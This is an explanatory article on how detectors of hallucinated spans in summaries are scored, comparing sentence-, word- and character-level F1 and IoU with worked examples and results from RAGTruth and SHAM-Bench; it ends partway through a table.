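# How to score detectors that mark hallucinated spans in summaries

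## What an error-span detector outputs and what it is compared with

People increasingly use language models to summarise news articles, meetings and reports. The summaries are fluent, but some contain statements that the source text does not support. An error-span detector takes a source text and its summary as input and marks the words in the summary that lack support.

To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on summaries in which people have already marked the errors, then compare the two sets of marks. There are several ways to make this comparison, and they can rank the same detectors differently. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored a single prediction against human marks at four levels of detail, using the usual measure for each. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00, where 1.00 is perfect.

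### Hallucinations and spans

The term "hallucination" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. For summaries, a hallucination is content that the source text contradicts or does not support. Belikova and Rykov classify statements as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to the evidence at hand. Contradicted and undetermined statements both count as hallucinations. The other meaning concerns whether a statement is true. Researchers call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality, and a summary can have either without the other. If a news story gets the date of an election wrong, a summary that copies the date is faithful but false, while one that corrects it is true but counts as a hallucination when measured against the source.

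*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucinations against world knowledge rather than a source text. As a substitute for world knowledge, it uses the web documents that a search algorithm ranks as most relevant. A detector built to this definition and one built to the source-based definition can label the same sentence differently even when both work as intended.

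A span is a continuous stretch of text, identified by the positions of its first and last characters, with spaces and punctuation counted as characters. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) formally define the detector's task. Given a source and a text generated from it, the detector returns the set of spans that the source contradicts or does not support, or the empty set if there are none. Dong and colleagues give the end of a span as the first character after it, while Belikova and Rykov give the last character inside it, so mixing the two conventions puts the end of every span off by one character.

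A gold span is a span that human annotators marked as hallucinated. "Gold" is the usual word for whatever a system has to match, but the annotators' marks can still be disputed. A clean summary is one in which the annotators marked nothing.

### Precision, recall and F1

Almost every comparison of marks uses the same three numbers. Precision is the share of what the detector marked that the annotators marked too. Recall is the share of what the annotators marked that the detector found. If a detector flags 10 items, the annotators flagged 8, and 6 items are on both lists, then precision is 6/10, or 0.60, and recall is 6/8, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

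F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this case F1 is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, which matters because hallucinated words are rare. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a collection of test sets for error-span detectors, reports an average of 3.6 hallucinated words per summary of 124 words in one standard test set. On those summaries, a detector that marked every word would have perfect recall and a precision of about 0.03. The ordinary average of the two is above 0.5, but F1 is about 0.06. Plain accuracy would mislead in the other direction, because a detector that marked nothing would classify about 97% of the words correctly.

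The definitions do not specify what an item is. It can be a whole summary, a sentence, a word, a single character or a span. Spans cause most of the trouble in scoring detectors, because someone has to decide how closely two spans must match to count as being on both lists.

### What detectors put out

Some detectors need access to the internal signals of the model that wrote the summary, while others use only the text. Scoring depends on the form of the detector's output, not on how the detector works.

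A sentence classifier returns one verdict per sentence. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained small models that take a document and a sentence and return a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or below counts as unsupported. To teach the models to check every fact in a sentence, they had GPT-4 write documents for part of the training data in which each fact needed two separate statements to support it. They then removed one statement of a pair so that the document no longer supported the sentence. One unsupported fact is enough to make a sentence unsupported, but the verdict does not show which fact it was. Tang and colleagues concede that it is hard to trace an error to a particular span with their models, and suggest splitting the sentence into its separate facts and checking each one.

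According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore, a sentence classifier from 2023, splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summary into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk and keeps each sentence's highest score, on the reasoning that support in one place is enough. The summary's overall score is the average of these highest scores. A sentence with a low score is probably hallucinated, so the individual scores can be used to locate errors.

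A token classifier labels every token in a text. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) builds one on ModernBERT, a language model that classifies text but does not generate it. The model takes in the source together with the text to check and outputs a probability of hallucination for each token of the text. The program then merges consecutive tokens that score above 0.5 into a span. The method needs little compute. The larger of the two versions has 396 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the models process 30 to 60 examples a second on a single graphics processor. But the span boundaries depend only on which tokens pass the threshold. If every word of "thousands of local families" scores above 0.5 except "of", the output is two spans, where a person would see one error.

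The remaining detectors are language models that generate their findings as text. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, to output the hallucinated spans when given a source and a response. They also tried GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo with no special training. Their prompt describes two types of error, conflict with the source and baseless information. The model must list the hallucinated passages in a format that a program can parse, or return an empty list if there are none. FAVA, the detector of Mishra and colleagues, retrieves five Wikipedia documents and then rewrites the whole passage with tags around the errors. Each tag gives the type of error, and where a small edit would fix the text, the edit appears beside it.

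These detectors return quoted words without positions, so the words must be located in the text before anyone can score the detectors by character. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), whose newer detector also writes its spans as text, find each position by searching the answer for the returned string. That works well if the string occurs exactly once. If "40" appears twice in a summary, the match is ambiguous, and if the model changed a word in copying, there is no match. Kovács and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they made test data by planting errors in correct answers, and they discarded any edit whose original wording they could not find exactly once.

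Word-level marks convert easily into coarser labels, since any sentence or summary that contains a marked word can be flagged. But Belikova and Rykov point out that a verdict on a whole response does not show which spans are wrong unless some further procedure locates the error. Anyone comparing MiniCheck with LettuceDetect therefore has to score by sentence, as Huang and Lane do.

### RAGTruth

Much of this work takes its human marks from one dataset, RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues built it to study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents it is given. They assembled 2,965 inputs for three tasks: answering questions from short retrieved passages, writing descriptions of businesses from Yelp records, and summarising news articles. Six models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B) responded once to each input, producing 17,790 responses.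 The dataset's main attraction is that nobody planted the errors. However, all six models date from 2023, and current models may well make different kinds of mistakes.

Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response and gave each span a type. If their annotations differed considerably, the response received a third review. The annotators agreed more often on whether a response contained a hallucination than on where it was.

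There are four types of hallucination, because each one either conflicts with the source or introduces baseless information, and is either evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the source reported that most of a group of injured people had travelled to Kathmandu by road, but a model wrote that a team had airlifted them. In a subtle conflict, a model changed "disparaging" to "disqualified" in a passage about trademark law. One response contained evident baseless information when it said, with no basis in the source, that a couple who divorced in 1968 "later reconciled". An example of subtle baseless information is a recipe in which the only addition was the word "cooked" before "onions".

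Niu and colleagues count a statement as hallucinated if the source does not contain it, even if it may well be true. Models often get such details wrong, they argue, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date. They gave these spans an extra label so that users with a more lenient standard can exclude them. In the summaries, the label covers 175 of 2,072 spans, about 8%.

The summarisation part consists of 5,658 summaries of 943 articles. At least one hallucination appears in 1,686 summaries (30%), and the other 3,972 contain none. A hallucinated summary typically has one gold span, and the average is 1.2. The hallucination rate depends heavily on the model that wrote the summary. GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated in 54 of its 943 summaries and Mistral-7B in 617.

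Niu and colleagues scored detectors on this material at two levels. Response-level scoring checks whether the detector flagged the responses that contain a hallucination. Character-level scoring measures how many characters the detector's marks share with the gold spans. On summaries, the Llama-2-13B they trained had an F1 of 59.1% at the response level and 38.8% at the character level, while GPT-4-turbo, which was only prompted, had 47.6% and 24.1%. Neither method scores individual sentences or counts how many separate errors a detector found.

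Scores have risen since, but less than one might expect. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the two best detectors reached a character-level F1 of 57.6% and 55.7% on summaries. Both were language models trained for the task by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts according to how well they score. LettuceDetect's larger version scored 44.6%. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 36.5% when prompted, with a recall of 68.4% and a precision of 24.9%.

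That last figure means that three quarters of the characters GPT-5 marked lay outside the gold spans. GPT-5 may have raised false alarms, found real errors that the annotators had missed, or found the right errors but marked a few words too many around each. These cases are very different, and may not all be faults, but they get the same score.

### One summary and three detectors

An invented example is small enough for anyone to count the characters. The summary is:

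> The council approved the budget on Tuesday. It will close 40 schools by June, affecting thousands of families.

In the source, the number of schools is 14, and there is nothing about families. The annotators mark two gold spans: "40", which the source contradicts, and "affecting thousands of families", which the source does not support. Closing 14 schools may affect thousands of families, but a faithfulness test only checks whether the source supports the claim. The first sentence of the summary is correct.

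Three detectors process the summary. Positions in the table are counted from the first letter of the summary, and each span includes its start and end positions.

| Marked by | Span | Positions | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | "40" | 59–60 | 2 |
| Annotators | "affecting thousands of families" | 79–109 | 31 |
| Detector A | "40 schools" | 59–68 | 10 |
| Detector B | "affecting thousands of families" | 79–109 | 31 |
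| Detector C | "40 schools" | 59–68 | 10 |
| Detector C | "thousands of families" | 89–109 | 21 |

Which detector did best depends on whether exact boundaries matter. Detector A caught the wrong number, arguably the more serious of the two errors, but missed the error about the families. Detector B made one mark with exact boundaries but missed the wrong number, so someone who relied on it would believe that 40 schools are to close. Detector C marked both errors but got both boundaries wrong, since it included "schools" and left out "affecting". An editor correcting the summary would probably choose C, while an examiner who accepts only exact marks would have to choose B.

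## Sentence-level scoring and the detail it discards

The simplest way to compare a detector's marks with the annotators' marks is to ignore the exact words and ask which sentences each side marked. Huang and Lane write the rule for this as a formula. A program splits the summary into sentences u₁ to uₘ. With S as the set of gold spans, the gold label of sentence j is:

zⱼ = 1 if at least one span in S overlaps uⱼ, and 0 otherwise

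Projection labels a sentence positive if at least one of its characters falls inside a marked span. Applying this rule to the reference spans gives the reference labels, and doing the same with the predicted spans gives the detector's labels. Sentence-level F1 is ordinary F1 computed over sentences.

In the council example, the first sentence contains no gold span and the second contains two, so the gold labels are 0 and 1. Detectors A, B and C mark text only in the second sentence, so their labels are also 0 and 1 and each has a sentence-level F1 of 1.0. Yet A did not mark the claim about families, and B did not mark the incorrect number of schools. A detector that found neither error and marked only "by June", which the annotators accepted as correct, would also score 1.0.

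### Why researchers score by sentence

The main advantage of sentence-level scoring is that it doesn't penalize small disagreements about where an error begins and ends. Detector C included "schools" and left out "affecting", and neither difference lowers its score. Huang and Lane give a real example from FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten language models. The detector marked every word that the annotators had marked, plus two other words for each of those. Its word-level F1 is 0.50, and its sentence-level F1 is 1.0. If the extra words are harmless, the sentence-level score is fairer.

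The sentence-level score is harder to defend in another of their examples, a one-sentence translation of a technical description. The annotators marked only one in 24 of the words that the detector marked, and the detector found half of the annotators' words. Its word-level F1 is 0.08, but its sentence-level F1 is again 1.0, because the text has only one sentence and a mark anywhere in it would have earned full credit.

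The tolerance also applies only within a sentence. If a detector marked "Tuesday. It will close 40 schools", its span would touch both sentences of the council summary. Precision would fall to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, although this is the same kind of mistake as including "schools".

A second reason for scoring by sentence is that it works for detectors that output no spans. The verdicts of MiniCheck and AlignScore can serve as labels without projection. Sentence scoring also works for test sets whose annotators never marked spans, including several for summaries. For *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), professional linguists judged 3,966 sentences from 1,479 summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. They labelled each sentence consistent or inconsistent with the source, and explained in writing what was wrong with the inconsistent ones.

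Labelling whole sentences was still slow. Annotators took an average of 36 minutes for a set of five summaries, including some judgements about topic and relevance. Tang and colleagues left out errors that extend beyond a single sentence because the task was already so complex. Agreement was limited even at the sentence level. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the meetings. The written explanations showed that annotators had often rejected a sentence because the summary was incomplete or off topic, although neither problem makes a sentence unfaithful. Tang and colleagues reviewed the explanations and removed these labels.

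Sentence labels are also easy to combine. In FRANK, a dataset of news summaries, three annotators judged each sentence and the majority decided the label, according to *TRUE* (2022), which brings together several such datasets. Spans are harder to combine because someone must first decide what the annotators are voting on. Checking whole sentences is also cheaper for detectors. In *MiniCheck*, splitting sentences into separate facts made checking two to four times as expensive and raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

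One label for the whole summary would take even less work, but such labels may be less reliable. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on summaries of the main topics of the council meetings. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, was 56.6% when it judged each summary as a whole and 74.7% when it judged the sentences one by one and rejected any summary with a rejected sentence.

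People may have a similar difficulty. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of its sentences are faithful, although the usual rule is that every sentence must be. They had five language models judge every sentence in four test sets, then checked whether the summary labels correlated better with the average of the sentence verdicts or with the strict rule. The average fitted better for all five models in two test sets and for three of the five in the other two.

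This evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the two clear cases is HaluEval, whose "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with the articles, so we can learn little from the labels about how annotators judge. In the other, the program that split the texts into sentences often produced fragments. The errors Zhang and colleagues found by hand are more persuasive. In one summary that annotators had accepted, Barcelona were six points clear, while in the source their manager was six games from winning the title.

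### Several errors in one sentence

A single label can obscure multiple errors in a sentence, just as it can in a summary. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to break the sentences of TofuEval and MSumBench, another dataset with sentence labels, into separate facts. Sentences averaged 4.7 facts in TofuEval and 5.0 in MSumBench, and 99.4% contained at least two. Each sentence label therefore covers about five facts to check. When two of the five are wrong, a detector that finds only one gets the same credit as a detector that finds both.

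Sentence-level scoring doesn't measure whether a detector found every error in a sentence or just one. This matters little in RAGTruth, where hallucinated summaries have 1.2 gold spans on average, so two errors rarely share a sentence. It matters more for summaries with many errors, where a detector could miss half of them and still flag every sentence it should.

The number of facts in a sentence also affects the gold labels if people assign them directly. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison one level down, using human labels for sentences and model verdicts for facts. The average verdict fitted the human labels better than the strict rule in all ten comparisons. This alone proves little, because the strict rule is very sensitive to model mistakes. If a model wrongly rejects one supported fact in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one fact in 41% of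 sentences with five supported facts.

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at sentences that annotators had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged an unsupported fact. These made up 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful in TofuEval and 9.8% in MSumBench. They read ten from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. If those proportions held, about one in twenty sentences labelled faithful would contain an error, but this estimate is based on only twenty sentences.

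Some of the confirmed errors are much like the "40" in the council example. One sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386. Another said that sales-tax collection had risen by 40%, when it had risen to 40% from 32% a year earlier.

Sentence labels projected from spans are stricter in principle than labels given to whole sentences. If an annotator marks a single wrong digit, the whole sentence becomes positive, whereas someone judging the sentence as a whole may still label it correct. Sentence-level F1 scores on TofuEval and RAGTruth can therefore measure detectors against different standards, even when they use the same formula.

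### Long sentences and where they end

A detector is more likely to hit a long sentence by chance than a short one. The council summary has 110 characters, 66 of them in the second sentence, so a detector that marked one character at random would score 1.0 about 60% of the time. Length can also hurt a detector, because a long, entirely correct sentence offers more opportunities for a false alarm, and one wrongly marked word is enough to cause one.

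The score also depends on the program that splits the text. Suppose it split the council summary at the comma as well as at the full stops. "It will close 40 schools by June" and "affecting thousands of families" would become separate units, both positive in the gold labels. Detectors A and B would each find one of the two and score 0.67, while C would find both and keep its 1.0. C would then come out ahead, even though the summary and the marks had not changed.

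Splitting is fairly reliable on ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues split the text with spaCy, a language-processing library, and counted the units that were too unclear or fragmentary to judge. These made up 2% to 11% of the units in three of their test sets, but 54% in the fourth, which consists largely of answers to questions and isolated claims. Headings, bullet points or citations in a summary could well cause similar trouble, so anyone who publishes a sentence-level score should name the splitter.

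Some errors involve more than one sentence. Two correct statements can appear in an order that implies a false sequence of events, and a pronoun can refer to the wrong person. Detectors that check each sentence in isolation, such as MiniCheck, cannot determine what "It" refers to in the council summary. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to rewrite sentences from seven datasets so that they would make sense alone. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but did not improve accuracy. Missing context may therefore matter less in practice than expected, at least on those datasets.

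### When the exact words matter

How much the lost detail matters depends on what happens to a flagged sentence. If a program deletes it or asks a model to rewrite it, the sentence is the natural unit, and detectors A, B and C are equally useful. However, deletion would remove the correct June deadline from the council summary, along with any mention of the closures.

An editor who relied on detector B to correct the sentence would remove the claim about families and publish the wrong number of schools. An editor who treated B's mark only as a warning could find both errors, but would have to check every fact in the sentence. A program that rewrites only the marked words would leave the wrong number in place. Huang and Lane list this kind of correction among the main uses of span detection, along with training models on more precise feedback. A sentence-level F1 of 1.0 is poor evidence that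 a detector is suited to either use.

### The same detectors scored both ways

Huang and Lane score detectors by word as well as by sentence. They call the word-level score span-level F1, but the items are tokens, and a token is positive if any span overlaps it. In the council example, the gold spans contain five words, and Detector A marked two words, one of them correct. If each word is one token, Detector A's precision is 0.50, its recall 0.20 and its F1 0.29. The table shows how much the three detectors' scores change with the choice of unit.

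| Detector | F1 by sentence | F1 with an extra cut at the comma | F1 by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The choice of unit also helps explain why Belikova and Rykov got scores from 0.27 to 1.00 when they scored a single prediction in four ways. Their four sets of annotations mark characters, words, entities (names and similar expressions) and sentences, respectively. The metric changes along with the unit, so their example doesn't show how much each contributes to the spread. It does support their conclusion that two scores are comparable only if both the unit and the metric are the same.

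A change in scores would matter less if the detectors still ranked in the same order, which SHAM-Bench makes it possible to check. Huang and Lane built it by converting six existing human-annotated datasets into a common format. It has nine test partitions and 6,461 examples, covering summarisation, translation, biographies, descriptions of structured data and two kinds of question answering. Summaries make up 56% of the examples.

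They tested seven detection methods. Five output spans: LettuceDetect, FAVA, the Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth, a prompted GPT-5-mini (a smaller relative of GPT-5), and PsiloQA, a token classifier trained on answers that language models gave without seeing the relevant text. The other two, MiniCheck and AlignScore, give only sentence verdicts, so they have no word-level score.

| Detector | All tasks, by word | All tasks, by sentence | Summaries, by word | Summaries, by sentence |
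|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.638 | 0.469 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.691 | 0.495 | 0.726 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.638 | 0.541 | 0.714 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.540 | 0.376 | 0.572 |
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.484 | 0.359 | 0.599 |
| MiniCheck | – | 0.632 | – | 0.737 |
| AlignScore | – | 0.595 | – | 0.699 |

The ranking of detectors changes depending on whether they are scored by word or by sentence. Across all tasks, the model trained on RAGTruth scores highest by word, and GPT-5-mini scores highest by sentence. On summaries, LettuceDetect scores highest by word, and MiniCheck, which could not be scored by word, scores highest by sentence.

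The RAGTruth model's lead in word-level scoring is probably due partly to its training. RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the examples in SHAM-Bench, including all the examples for two of the six tasks. A model trained on the same annotators' marks can learn both what they count as an error and how much text they tend to mark for each one. Sentence-level scoring removes most of the benefit of knowing their habits. GPT-5-mini had no such training, and Huang and Lane attribute many of its apparent failures to disagreement over span boundaries.

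The gap between the sentence-level and word-level scores varies greatly with the data. On RAGTruth's summaries, it is below 0.04 for every detector, because most of those summaries have no hallucinations and a detector that correctly marks nothing gets full credit under both scores. On the summaries that Huang and Lane call Zhou, after a 2021 dataset's first author, the gap is between 0.21 and 0.37. PsiloQA, for example, scores 0.906 by sentence and 0.547 by word on these summaries.

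The Zhou summaries are unusual because they came from models that predate large language models, and 91% contain a hallucination. They average only 20.5 words, of which 9.5 are hallucinated, so many are probably a single sentence. On single-sentence summaries, a detector that marked every word would label the 91% with a hallucination correctly and the clean 9% incorrectly. Its precision, recall and F1, averaged over those summaries, would all be 0.91. PsiloQA's sentence-level precision and recall are also both 0.91.

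PsiloQA's word-level scores on the Zhou summaries are also close to those of a detector that marks everything. On average, 46.6% of the words in a Zhou summary are hallucinated, so marking every word would give a precision of 0.47. Recall would be 0.91, if a false alarm on a clean summary counts as zero. PsiloQA has a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.89. Its training may explain the similarity, since 96% of its training examples contain hallucinations. On RAGTruth's summaries, most of which are clean, its sentence-level F1 is 0.092.

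PsiloQA nevertheless has the highest sentence-level F1 of all seven methods on the Zhou summaries. GPT-5-mini follows with 0.885 and MiniCheck with 0.875, but none of the seven beats the 0.91 that comes from flagging every sentence. Scoring by word reveals the excess marks but does not fully solve the problem. PsiloQA still ranks second of five, just behind LettuceDetect's 0.559, because nearly half of the words are hallucinated.

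This dataset strongly influences the summarisation results because it supplies 1,995 of the 3,640 summaries. Without it, the model trained on RAGTruth would rise from sixth place to first, with an average sentence-level F1 of 0.62, and GPT-5-mini would drop from second to fifth, with 0.53. But RAGTruth supplies 900 of the 1,645 summaries that remain, which favours the model trained on it. On FaithBench alone, GPT-5-mini leads with 0.493, and the model trained on RAGTruth scores 0.349.

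## Character-level overlap and its penalty for shifted boundaries

Character-level scoring treats every character of the summary as an item. It keeps the location information that sentence-level scoring discards, and it is the usual way to score detectors on RAGTruth.

Let G be the set of character positions inside any gold span, and P the set of positions inside any span that the detector marked. With |P| for the number of positions in P, and P ∩ G for the positions that both sets contain:

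precision = |P ∩ G| ÷ |P|

recall = |P ∩ G| ÷ |G|

F1 = 2 × |P ∩ G| ÷ (|P| + |G|)

The third line is the harmonic mean of the first two, rearranged. Dong and colleagues define the score this way but call it "span-level F1". The name is common and a little misleading, because the formula uses only the positions in the two sets, not which spans they came from.

Intersection over union (IoU) uses the same sets. It divides the shared characters by the characters that either side marked:

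IoU = |P ∩ G| ÷ |P ∪ G|

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition on detecting hallucinations in answers to questions, used IoU. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), which introduced PsiloQA, also uses IoU and adds average precision for detectors that give each character a probability. Average precision lowers the threshold in steps and sums the precision at each one, weighted by the recall gained there, so nobody has to choose a single threshold such as LettuceDetect's 0.5. It isn't useful for detectors that only write out the spans they classify as hallucinated, because those spans have no comparable probabilities.

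F1 and IoU are undefined when both sets are empty, so a clean summary that the detector leaves unmarked needs a separate scoring rule.

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, compare ways of scoring programs that mark errors in translations. They count characters rather than words so that the result doesn't depend on how a program splits text into words, which also suits Chinese and Japanese. As a result, long words count for more than short ones. Perrella and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible, but it isn't for numbers, as the council example shows.

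### The council example by character

The gold spans contain 33 characters, 2 in "40" and 31 in "affecting thousands of families".

| Detector | Characters marked | Shared with gold | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| B | 31 | 31 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| C | 31 | 23 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Detector B scores far higher than C, even though C is the only detector that finds both errors and B fails to mark the incorrect number of schools. This miss lowers B's score by only 0.03.

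Almost all of A's loss comes from missing the long error. Marking the unnecessary word "schools" has little effect, since a detector that marked only "40" would still score just 0.11. A detector that marked the entire summary, including the correct first sentence, would score 0.46, about five times as much as A.

A had a word-level F1 of 0.29. The "40" is one of five gold words but only 2 of 33 gold characters, so character-level scoring gives a wrong number even less weight.

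### What a wrong boundary costs

Suppose a summary has one gold span of L characters, and the detector marks a span of the same length that starts d characters too late. The two spans share L − d characters, and each contains L, so:

F1 = 2(L − d) ÷ 2L = 1 − d/L

When d reaches L, the spans no longer touch and the score is 0. If the detector instead marks the whole gold span and e extra characters, the overlap is L and the prediction has L + e characters:

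F1 = 2L ÷ (2L + e)

A small shift lowers the score about twice as much as an extension of the same size, because it adds incorrect characters at one end and drops correct ones at the other. The next table shows the results of both formulas for errors of 1 character and of 8, the length of "schools" with the space before it.

| Gold span | Length | Shifted by 1 | Shifted by 8 | Extended by 1 | Extended by 8 |
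|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| A short phrase | 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| "affecting thousands of families" | 31 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| About twenty words | 120 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the mistake to the length of the span, so one extra word lowers the score much more when the span is a number than when it is a sentence. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the median span in RAGTruth is 5 words long and the mean is 9.4, so the third row is close to a typical case. But 10.5% of the spans are single words, and a detector that also marks one neighbouring word of the same length scores only about two thirds on those.

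A detector can also mark only part of the gold span. If it leaves out c characters, F1 is 2(L − c) ÷ (2L − c). In one of RAGTruth's question-answering examples, the source said that 3D ultrasounds work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. A model gave the wider range for the best pictures, and the annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", which is 58 characters. A detector that marked only "20 and 32", the part that an editor would change, would score 0.27.

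Human annotators lose points in the same way. Belikova and Rykov took the spans of one Mu-SHROOM annotator as the prediction and everything that any of the other annotators had marked as the reference. In 376 cases, that annotator's spans lay strictly inside the reference, and both sides had the same number of spans. Character-level F1 averaged only 0.605 in these cases, and IoU 0.503. When a prediction lies inside the reference, IoU is the share of the reference that it covers, so on average these annotators had marked about half of the reference text.

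For SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane found that the marks of a prompted GPT-5-mini touched 7,542 of 10,066 gold spans, or 74.9%. Where the detector marked too much, it overshot by 23 words on average, and where it marked too little, it fell short by 31. These figures look too large, because the benchmark's own totals give an average gold span of just under 7 words. Marking 23 extra words would reduce F1 on such a span to 0.37. The unit seems more likely to be characters, in which case F1 would be about 0.78.

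The penalty also causes trouble when the score is used to train a detector. Dong and colleagues reward a detector with its character-level F1 and report that a deviation of a single token can cut the reward from 1.0 to 0.2. The same drop would occur if the wrong number in the council summary were "5" and the detector marked "5 schools". During training, they accept any attempt that scores above 0.6, partly so that the detector doesn't learn the annotators' mistakes. But under the extension formula, this threshold allows far more extra characters on long spans than on short ones. A detector may add up to 41 characters to "affecting thousands of families" and still pass, but only 2 to "40".

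Their results on very short errors are hard to interpret for the same reason. On test responses with some of the shortest gold spans, just longer than a single number or date, their detector averaged 0.557 and one trained with standard reinforcement learning averaged 0.309. The lower-scoring detector may have missed more errors, or it may have found them but marked an extra word each time.

### Long errors count for more

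The score favors long errors over short ones even when a detector marks every boundary perfectly. In the council example, the claim about families is more than fifteen times as long as the wrong number, so finding it earns more than fifteen times as much recall.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* gives span lengths that we can use to estimate the effect across RAGTruth. Single-word spans make up 10.5% of the errors but only about 1% of the hallucinated words. Spans of up to five words make up 51% of the errors and at most 23% of the words. A detector that missed all spans of up to five words but marked the longer ones perfectly would still have a word-level F1 of at least 0.87. The character-level F1 should be similar.

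Perrella and colleagues argue that an error's length should not affect how much it counts. In the two usual schemes for annotating translations, each span marks one error, and the annotator gives it a severity that does not depend on its length, so a dropped "not" can be rated as more serious than a whole clumsy clause. A score that adds up characters replaces these severities with weights based on length. WMT, the main machine translation conference, used such a score, character-level F1, in its 2023 and 2024 competitions on error detection. The 2025 version differed mainly in counting a character once for every span that covers it. Perrella and colleagues consider both versions unsuitable and propose MPP, which scores each matched pair of spans separately before averaging.

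The argument applies only partly to summaries, because RAGTruth's annotators did not grade errors by severity. But they did distinguish evident errors from subtle ones, and Niu and colleagues count spans rather than characters when they compare how densely different models hallucinate.

A more practical objection to length weighting is that length often reflects how much text the annotator chose to include. Kovács and Recski reprint a RAGTruth answer about quartiles in which the model wrote "highest 75%" where the source had "lowest 75%" or "highest 25%". The annotators marked only those two words, which have 11 characters. The ultrasound error is of the same type, an evident conflict over figures. Its span has 58 characters, so it counts more than five times as much, although it does not seem five times as bad.

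Still, there are good reasons to weight spans by length. A sentence typically contains about five separate facts, so an invented sentence marked as one span may contain several falsehoods. If every span counted equally, that sentence would count no more than a single wrong digit. Length roughly measures how much of the summary a reader cannot rely on and, when the remedy is deletion, how much an editor has to cut. Length weighting also makes the score less dependent on how annotators divide the text. If they had marked "affecting" and "thousands of families" as two errors, the number of gold characters would hardly change, but under equal weights the passage would count twice.

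Weighting spans by length is appropriate for measuring how much of the unsupported text a detector finds, but not for measuring how many mistakes it catches. In news summaries, the number of mistakes caught is usually more important, because a wrong name, date or figure can do more damage than a sentence of padding.

### One error or several

Character-level scores also don't depend on how the marked text is divided into errors. Belikova and Rykov make this point about both F1 and IoU. Perrella and colleagues illustrate it with a translation that has three gold spans containing 11 characters in total. A detector that marked the same characters as 11 separate spans would score 1.0. But the annotation scheme they use adds up the severities of all errors, so a translation with 11 errors would be rated far worse than one with 3.

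The opposite mistake can also raise a detector's score. Suppose a detector marked a single span in the council summary, from "40" to "families". This would merge the two errors and include the June deadline, which is correct. The span's 51 characters would include all 33 gold characters, for an F1 of 0.79. That is higher than the score of detector C, which marked the errors separately and did not mark the deadline.

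Character-level scores ignore the number of spans, which can be useful. If LettuceDetect splits "thousands of local families" into two spans at "of", a character-level score deducts only for the few characters in the gap. A score that counts spans needs a rule for whether the detector found one error, two or none. Perrella and colleagues concede that the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The number of spans is irrelevant if an editor only needs to see which words are doubtful, but it matters if a program reports how many errors a summary contains or asks a person to confirm each one.

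*ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations in the responses of models that use software tools, pairs predicted spans with gold spans because this rewards a detector for recovering whole segments. A pair counts only if its IoU exceeds 0.75. The number of spans therefore affects the score, but the score is still sensitive to boundaries. If a predicted span covers a gold span of length L and extends past it by e, its IoU is L ÷ (L + e), so the extension must be shorter than a third of the gold span. Detector C would get no credit, since its two spans have IoUs of 0.20 and 0.68.

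### Whether F1 and IoU rank detectors alike

For a single text, each score can be calculated from the other:

IoU = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

IoU rises whenever F1 rises, so the two cannot disagree about which of two detectors did better on that text. In an appendix to *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane cite this relation as a reason to expect similar rankings from both. However, they score each text separately and average the results, and the relation does not survive averaging. Take two detectors and two summaries:

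| Detector | F1 on each summary | Average F1 | IoU on each summary | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.50 |
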